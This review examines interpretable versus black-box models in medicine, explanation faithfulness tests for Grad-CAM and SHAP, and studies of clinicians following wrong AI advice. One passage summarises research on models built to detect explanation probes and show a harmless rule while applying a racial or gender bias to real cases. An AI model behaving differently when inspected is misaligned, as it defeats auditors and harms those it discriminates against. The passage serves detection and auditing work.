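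An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma rule. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that rated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse. External validation could also miss the rule if the other hospitals admit people with asthma just as quickly. A trial in which the model influenced admissions could reveal the problem, but possibly only after patients had died.

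A post hoc explanation might well have revealed it too. A list showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have puzzled most doctors, and Cinà and colleagues have this kind of screening in mind for use before a trial. Rudin describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and even she concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

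The GA2M has a clearer advantage for repairs. Someone can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing anything else. If developers instead delete asthma from a neural network's inputs and retrain it, the network may recover part of the pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data. The same could happen if they retrained a GA2M, whose curves shift when correlated inputs are added or removed, so the safe repair is to edit the finished model.

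Reading the curves also has limits. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting them causally. The risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86, but they cannot say whether the first jump reflects retirement, or whether the second reflects doctors treating patients over 85 differently or is an artefact. The asthma rule was also easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors believe. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed.

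Size is another limit. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to study in full. Caruana and colleagues instead ranked the terms for each patient and showed the top six. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the first four were counts of earlier hospital stays. Such a list looks like a SHAP list, except that its numbers are the exact values the model added together to make its prediction. It also leaves out almost all of the model's terms.

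### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Many authors assume that developers must give up some accuracy to get a model that people can read. Rudin calls this a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful items in a table. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

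She also thinks that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't reflect how people build good models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She and her colleagues gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and the most accurate models they found were small.

The results from Caruana and colleagues mostly support her for health records. The figures are AUCs:

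| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GA2M (interpretable) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M did as well as or better than the black boxes in the table. The neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. But the simplest model came last on both tasks, and on the other pneumonia dataset it had scored 0.09 lower than the neural networks. The GA2M needed 56 terms for pneumonia and thousands for readmission. So even among interpretable models, there can be a trade-off between being quick for a doctor to understand and performing as well as a black box.

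Cinà and colleagues largely agree with Rudin. They say developers should use a simple interpretable model whenever possible, and cite one for stroke that performed as well as the most accurate algorithms. They disagree with Rudin mainly about what to do when no interpretable model is good enough. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

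Rudin suggests that regulators could either ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second, weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would show how often choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy. Many developers never try to build the interpretable version. Companies also have a financial reason not to, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

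### When a less accurate model might help patients more

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that when a black-box model is more accurate, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that patients gain something in return. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) responds that a blanket preference for accuracy could also lead to deaths, because patients benefit only if doctors act well on the model's output.

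Their main evidence is research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque. Some doctors also demand less accuracy from a model than its designers assume. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, pathologists said that a tool did not have to be very accurate if it only pointed them to suspicious areas, because they would examine those areas anyway.

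The Danish dispatchers who gained little from cardiac-arrest alerts may be an example of the problem, though Hildt notes that nobody has studied the cause. They may have distrusted a tool that gave no reasons, had too little training with it, or grown tired of false alarms. The software also tended to miss the same patients as they did, so its alerts could help less.

A made-up example shows what must be true for the argument to hold. A doctor judges 100 cases and gets 30 wrong. A black-box model is right in 25 of those 30 and wrong in 5 of the 70 that she got right. An interpretable model is right in 21 of the 30 and wrong in 7 of the 70. Alone, the black box would be right in 90 cases and the interpretable model in 84.

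Now suppose she accepts 60% of the black box's corrections but 80% of the interpretable model's, because she can see its reasons. Suppose also that she gives up 40% of her correct answers when either model contradicts them. With the black box she gains 15 correct answers and loses 2, a net gain of 13. With the interpretable model she gains about 17 and loses 2.8, a net gain of about 14, even though that model is less accurate. If seeing its reasons also made her accept its wrong advice more often, say 60% of the time, she would lose 4.2 correct answers instead of 2.8 and the advantage would disappear.

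Hatherley and colleagues show that the first result is possible, but cite no trial in which it happened. They acknowledge that it will often be uncertain in advance which model is better for patients. Their position is a good reply to anyone who would choose the more accurate model without further thought, but it does not establish that hospitals should choose the interpretable one. The public may not want hospitals to do so either. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

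### Can interpretable models read images?

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, because a rule list can use age or blood pressure but cannot do much with a million pixels. She still believes developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

Grote describes two versions of this idea. In what he calls strong interpretability by design, the whole model is simple, like a decision tree. He thinks such models are unlikely to replace the best image readers, since the breakthroughs in diagnosing disease from images all used deep learning. In the moderate version, developers keep a deep neural network but build in parts that people can follow.

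His main example is a model that Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, published in 2021 to judge whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant. Expert radiologists marked the edges of masses on a set of training images, because the edge is an important clue to cancer. The network learned typical examples from these images, and training penalised it for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. When it reads a new mammogram, it highlights the regions it used and compares them with the typical examples. The radiologist can see, for instance, that the model matched a ragged edge in her patient's image to a ragged edge it had learned from. She can then judge that comparison herself, which an ordinary heat map would not let her do.

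In this study the radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the model's was about 0.07 lower. That gap is noticeable for a decision about whether to order a biopsy, although Grote describes the results as close. Settling whether interpretability reduces accuracy would require comparing the model with an unconstrained network, and Grote finds it unclear how the model would do in that comparison. He adds that researchers still have to test whether the design reduces diagnostic errors and works for diseases whose visible signs are less well understood.

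He also discusses BagNets, networks that process small patches of an image and add up the evidence from each. They came close to the best models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their heat maps are faithful because they show what each patch contributed to the result, but the doctor still has to work out what the network detected in the patch.

One reason to accept slightly lower scores is that high ones can be misleading. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, which may differ at another hospital. A model that has to use signs of disease could do worse on the original test but better at other hospitals. Grote acknowledges that this is an empirical claim, which results from new black-box models could refute. If the trade-off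 is real, he would still prefer the more stable and better understood model, partly as a value judgement about risk.

He also admits that the two camps are hard to separate here. A model counts as interpretable if developers build a map of important regions into the last layers of the network, but as post hoc if they add the map afterwards. It is not obvious that the built-in map is always more faithful. In the mammography model, most of the network that makes the comparisons is still a black box.

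### When a clear model makes mistakes harder to spot

Even a perfectly faithful display may not help people catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw a clear model, with its inputs and their weights displayed, while others saw the same model as a black box. Participants who saw a clear model with only a few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

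The likely reason is that they had too much information to take in. Grote warns that in medicine, too, extra explanations can add to a clinician's mental load and make errors more likely.

These participants were not doctors, and their mistakes about apartment prices harmed nobody, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that doctors will accept good advice more often if they can inspect the model.

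Researchers and doctors discussed the asthma rule in a project meeting, with time to think and before the model had affected any patient. The participants in the apartment study, by contrast, had to read the weights and judge a case at the same time, which is closer to what a doctor would do on a busy ward. A hospital could ask a group of doctors to review every curve before it installs a model, and then show only the risk score at the bedside. But the doctor there could no longer see that the score had counted her patient's long-standing dementia as new confusion.

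## Do explanations describe what the model did?

Much of the dispute over post hoc explanations depends on how faithful they are. Nobody can check an explanation directly against a black box's computation, so researchers change the model or the image and see whether the explanation changes too. The best-known tests cover heat maps and feature attributions, but a language model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful.

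### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe one of the most common ways to make a heat map. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. For the emergency doctor's X-ray, Grad-CAM would go through these steps:

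1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and takes the raw score for pneumonia, before the network converts it to a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over all the cells of each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
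4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets any negative totals to zero.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it from blue to red.

Suppose one feature map responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to sharp bone edges and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the lower right lung, their values are 8 and 2, so the total is 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. In a cell over the shoulder, the values are 1 and 6. The total is −0.7, which the software sets to zero, so the shoulder stays blue.

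Even when every step works as intended, the heat map leaves out a lot. Step 4 discards evidence against pneumonia. Step 3 gives a feature map the same weight everywhere, so a hazy area can turn red even if the score depended on haze elsewhere. The grid is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give 14 × 14 cells as an example. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm across, which is larger than many nodules.

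### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A network stores what it learns in training in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random, and compared the saliency maps before and after. If a map still looks the same, it can't be showing what the trained network had learned.

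The tests used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were made random, as did maps of the plain gradient. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. A bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had been made random, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone.

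In a second experiment, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the heart and ribs, and a doctor could easily mistake the result for a sign of what the network had used.

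Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the random-weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. Five failed for a network that detected pneumothorax (air around the lung), and two failed for one that detected pneumonia. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both networks, although the last two had failed on photographs. A method passed if the random network's map differed from the original by more than the maps of two different X-rays usually differed from each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this threshold may have been low, which may explain why those two methods passed.

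Newer studies still use the test, with mixed results. In *LAYER* (2025), the saliency scores for a model of low back pain shrank significantly when the model's weights were randomised. The method passed, but only weakly, because scores can shrink without their pattern changing. *FedXCrop* (2026) measured the pattern, but only on 40 apple images from a crop-disease dataset. After the researchers randomised the final classifier, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.75, which means much of its map did not depend on what the classifier had learned.

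*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing such checks necessary but not sufficient. A map could change whenever the network's weights change and still highlight the wrong area. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also cites research on important shortcomings of tests that randomise a network from the top down.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Another approach is to have radiologists outline the disease and see whether the heat map covers the same area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven heat map methods and ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew its own to show how well human experts agree with the reference.

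All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outline was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (24.0% in the version published in 2022). The pixel it highlighted most strongly also fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

The gap was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, as expected from a coarse grid. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung. Its maps also matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, so doctors would tend to get the worst maps when they most need help. Larger networks may not solve this. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve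 Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which included X-rays of pneumothorax, found no consistent improvement with model size.

Arun and colleagues made a similar comparison and added a simple baseline. They averaged all the markings from their training and validation images into a single map, then used that map for every patient. The scores below measure how well the highlighted pixels match the marked ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

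| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same blob for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the blob. A hospital that wants software to show where the disease is should therefore buy a network trained for that purpose, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

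These figures measure how well a heat map locates the disease, not how faithfully it shows what the model used. A map with poor overlap may still be faithful, because the model may have used something outside the outline.

The model in Saporta and colleagues' study detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 35.7% of the images. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to locate a thin tube. Or the model may have relied on something else in the images, such as the look of a portable film, and the map may have shown this correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

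A map can also match the radiologist's outline without being faithful to the model. XRAI located disease best in Arun and colleagues' study but failed the random-weight test for both diseases.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Researchers can test whether a model used an area of an image by removing that area and running the model again. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) describes a way to do this for mammograms. The software fills in the lesion with values from the surrounding tissue and records how far the cancer score drops. It then does the same to up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the score drops by 3 points for the lesion and by an average of 1 point for the other areas, the model relies on the lesion more than on random tissue, and a heat map that highlights the lesion would be at least partly right.

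To test the heat map separately, the software removes between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels, starting with either the most or the least highlighted ones. If the map is faithful, the score should drop further when the most highlighted pixels are removed first.

Popular methods can do badly on tests of this kind. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a saliency map ranked highest and measured how well the model's prediction held up. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for a random selection of pixels. The best method, Guided Integrated Gradients, scored 0.735.

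The researchers nevertheless found Grad-CAM's maps more focused and easier to understand, and they advise caution about the test partly because it contradicted that impression. This is a weak reason, since Adebayo and colleagues had shown that visual impressions can mislead. If the test is right, Grad-CAM's maps were plausible but not very faithful.

A better reason for caution is that removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data. A grey square over the lung might lower the model's score only because the training images had no such squares. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that filling removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. It adds that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, need a different masking technique that medical imaging researchers do not yet commonly use.

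The tests are therefore still unsettled. There is strong evidence, at least for photographs, that some methods barely depend on the trained model. It is much less certain how faithful Grad-CAM is for a particular medical model.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

Two correct calculations of feature attributions can give different answers for the same patient. SHAP, a feature attribution method, uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the winnings rise when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. In a risk model, the players are the patient's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

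A hypothetical model uses only lactate. The average risk is 0.2 and this patient's risk is 0.8, which leaves a difference of 0.6 to divide among the inputs. Her record also contains creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The model doesn't use creatinine, but it is perfectly correlated with lactate in the data.

Until lactate is added, the software has to use a substitute value. The interventional version of the Shapley value draws missing values at random from other patients, regardless of which values have already been added for this patient. The conditional version draws them only from patients who match her on those values.

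| Order of joining | Interventional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then creatinine | Lactate +0.6, creatinine 0 | Lactate +0.6, creatinine 0 |
| Creatinine, then lactate | Lactate +0.6, creatinine 0 | Lactate 0, creatinine +0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | Lactate +0.6, creatinine 0 | Lactate +0.3, creatinine +0.3 |

The two versions differ when creatinine is added first. In the interventional version, lactate is still random, so the expected risk stays at 0.2 and creatinine gets no credit. In the conditional version, the patient's lactate can be inferred from her creatinine, so the expected risk rises to 0.8 and creatinine gets all the credit.

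The interventional answer correctly describes what the model computed, because the model never uses creatinine. The conditional version describes which inputs carry information about the model's output. A doctor who saw +0.3 for creatinine might repeat the kidney test, even though no result could change the score.

However, if a model used both inputs, the interventional version would require running it on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a high creatinine with a normal lactate. Nobody knows whether the model's outputs would be sensible for those combinations.

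*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. Lactate and creatinine would then share a single entry of +0.6, which is accurate but doesn't tell the doctor which of them the model used.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on news articles, photographs, and data about defendants and loan applicants.

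For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same position in their rankings. For photographs, agreement depended on the level of detail. LIME and SHAP, which divided each photograph into large regions, ranked those regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

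Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. As with the two versions of the Shapley value, the methods may measure different things. But if a hospital's software displays only one list, the doctor can't tell that another method would have produced a different one.

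None of these datasets was medical. The problem may be at least as bad for health records, which can have many more inputs, since the methods disagreed more about loan applicants, described by 20 inputs, than about defendants, described by seven. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, which hardly needs a post hoc explanation.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

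Some questions are beyond even a correctly computed attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output:

sum of attributions = f(patient) − average of f

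It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

A model with a single input shows the problem with completeness. Suppose it predicts a risk of 50% at a lactate of 4, and its average prediction is 20%. Lactate must get plus 30 points, because no other input can share the difference. At a lactate of 3.5, the predicted risk might be 45% in one such model and 60% in another. The attribution at 4 is the same in both, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether a lower lactate would reduce the predicted risk. Similarly, lactate would get zero for a patient whose predicted risk was exactly average, even if a small change in lactate would double that risk.

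Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, users who rely only on such attributions cannot generally do better than random guessing at questions such as whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, like a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Any rule for reading the attributions will be wrong about some models, but SHAP may still give the right impression of many others, and it works for linear models. But the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

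Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly with different inputs, much as Babic and colleagues suggested.

### Hiding a bias from the explanation

A dishonest developer can control what the explanation shows. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered versions of a real case. LIME adds random noise to the inputs, and SHAP replaces some of them with values from background data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that these altered cases often look different from real ones, so a second program can learn to tell them apart. They used such a program to build models that applied a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to altered ones.

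Some of these models classified defendants purely by race, and others classified loan applicants purely by gender. Slack and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the people in their tests. A similar medical model might give uninsured patients lower priority while its explanations listed only blood results.

Someone has to build this trick into a model deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often explanations are unfaithful for models built without it. But it matters to a regulator who wants to use explanations to detect discrimination. Comparing results between groups of real patients would still expose the bias, because the model applies its biased rule to them.

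### Finding shortcuts across many images

Despite these failures, researchers have used explanations to find real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset. In medicine, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined the kind of Covid-19 detectors that Grote cites. The networks in the study did well on new X-rays from the same sources as the training data, but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

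Saliency maps helped reveal the Covid-19 detector's shortcuts by highlighting features such as text markers and shoulders across many images. DeGrave and colleagues also used another network to redraw X-rays so that they looked more or less like Covid-19 cases, and they changed suspected features in the images to see whether the detector's output changed.

This is good evidence that saliency maps can be faithful enough to help researchers find a fault. Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that such tools are useful for debugging.

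The study does not show how often the maps would miss a fault. Researchers become suspicious when a map highlights a shoulder, but a map that highlights a lung looks normal whether or not it shows what the network used. Saliency maps are also poorly suited to detecting shortcuts that cover the whole image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter films, a network could learn to recognise the hospital by the brightness, and no single area of the map would stand out.

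## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

A misleading explanation does the most harm when it leads a doctor to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected. The extent of that harm depends on how often doctors accept wrong advice in the first place. Published rates range from 6% to more than half, partly because researchers count different things.

### The early research

Much of the early research on automation bias was about pilots, who might act on a warning light without reading the instruments. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the evidence from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most studies found that clinicians did better overall with computer advice, but Goddard and colleagues warned that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician abandons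 a right answer after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, reports that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed.

These percentages look small because they include every case, even those where the computer was right. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases and the computer is wrong about ten. She would have got eight of those ten right on her own, but in six of the eight she switches to the computer's wrong answer. Her rate is 6%, although the wrong advice misled her in three quarters of the cases where it could.

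Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 26% increase in the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement when the advice is wrong. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who errs in 20 of 100 cases on her own would err in about 25 with wrong advice.

### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known recent experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. As Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

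| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested its staff only with a well-functioning AI could easily miss how much they differ in skill.

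Wrong advice may not account for the full 60-point drop in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how radiologists perform without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced group would have rated only half of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 points.

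AI can mislead clinicians by giving a wrong rating, and it can also cause omission errors by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They were also less likely to look at the lesion and spent less time looking at it.

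*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who still made the error after opening the information that contradicted the computer, which researchers call "looking but not seeing."

### ChatGPT with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models are still vulnerable to automation bias. In this 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use their usual references. Half of the physicians received them unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three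 of the six recommendations.

Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

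These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the planted errors affected scores only in the other three, the group shown the errors scored about 23 points lower on those cases, twice the overall difference.

Like the mammogram study, this trial had no group without AI. If such a group had scored 75%, the unchanged recommendations would have raised scores by ten points, and the flawed set would have lowered them by less than two. The difference between the two groups would then mostly reflect how much good advice helps. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians, but not whether training made them less vulnerable.

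### Comparing doctors with themselves

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) measured a baseline by testing the same people twice. The 259 participants in Sweden were mostly trainee GPs and medical students. They looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether the ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the drum. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with probability scores from a supposed AI. One of the researchers had invented the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

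Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with right advice, and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. The 58-point gap between the two sets in the second round, with AI advice, overstates the effect of wrong advice, because the three photographs were harder to begin with. Participants had already done 26 points worse on them without any AI.

The study also shows how much the rate depends on what researchers count. In 322 cases, a participant answered correctly alone and then saw wrong advice. The participant gave up the correct answer in 174 of these cases (54%). Those 174 cases make up only 3% of all 5,439 answers, which is below the range that Goddard and colleagues found.

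The advice may not have caused all 174 changes, because some people change their minds when they see a difficult image again. Participants also gave up 284 of the 3,132 right answers that the AI agreed with, according to the study's count of individual decisions. That number may be too high, because the study's tables are inconsistent about how accurate participants were when the AI was right.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model. An advantage of this design is that the errors came from the model itself. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common type of DNA test.

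In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a participant whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side. Correct advice led a participant to fix a mistake in only 29. The AI still improved the estimates on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

Both results can be true because people tend to compromise between their own estimate and the AI's. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

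weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when they are independent and about equally good. But if the true figure in the example is 22%, her final estimate puts the sample above the threshold for DNA testing when it should be below. The laboratory might then test a sample with too few tumour cells and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent.

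The participants did not make a second set of estimates without AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes might have happened anyway. The AI's display included typical examples and marked cells as explanations. Every participant saw these explanations, so only a trial that varies them could show whether they made a difference.

### The mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor can also agree with a wrong AI because she would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random. In the other 120, the researchers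 recorded what it would have suggested.

When doctors could see a wrong main suggestion from the assistant, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Most of the agreement that looks like over-reliance may therefore have been doctors and the assistant independently making the same mistake. Doctors and language models can both mistake an unusual disease for a common one that resembles it.

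After adjustment, agreement with the wrong suggestion was 17 percentage points higher when doctors were shown it, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). The results are therefore consistent with wrong suggestions having no effect, and also with their misleading doctors in more than a third of the consultations where they appeared.

Visible suggestions also increased agreement when the assistant was right, from about 64% of those consultations to 82%. Overall, the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors could not look anything up. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did better without the assistant, though the researchers consider this result exploratory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company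 that makes the assistant.

### Experience and time pressure

Experienced doctors are more often right despite wrong advice, partly because they are more often right without it. In the eardrum study, accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among medical students. Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians, but a 20-point drop is hard to reconcile with that claim. These physicians did lose a smaller share of their right answers, about a third compared with about half for the students.

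*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. Twenty-one clinicians assessed four children's records for autism, two of them with an AI that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, trainees never reached the right answer, while clinicians who had completed their training did so 67% of the time. However, only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so two or three different answers would have changed the result considerably.

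The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience categories, a total of 0.18 between those with less than 5 years of experience and those with more than 15.

Experience with the task and experience with the software can affect reliance differently. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* explains that Goddard and colleagues found conflicting evidence. Confidence in one's own judgement reduces reliance, but familiarity with a technology can make clinicians doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. Over ten years, a radiologist may become better at reading scans but less suspicious of the software.

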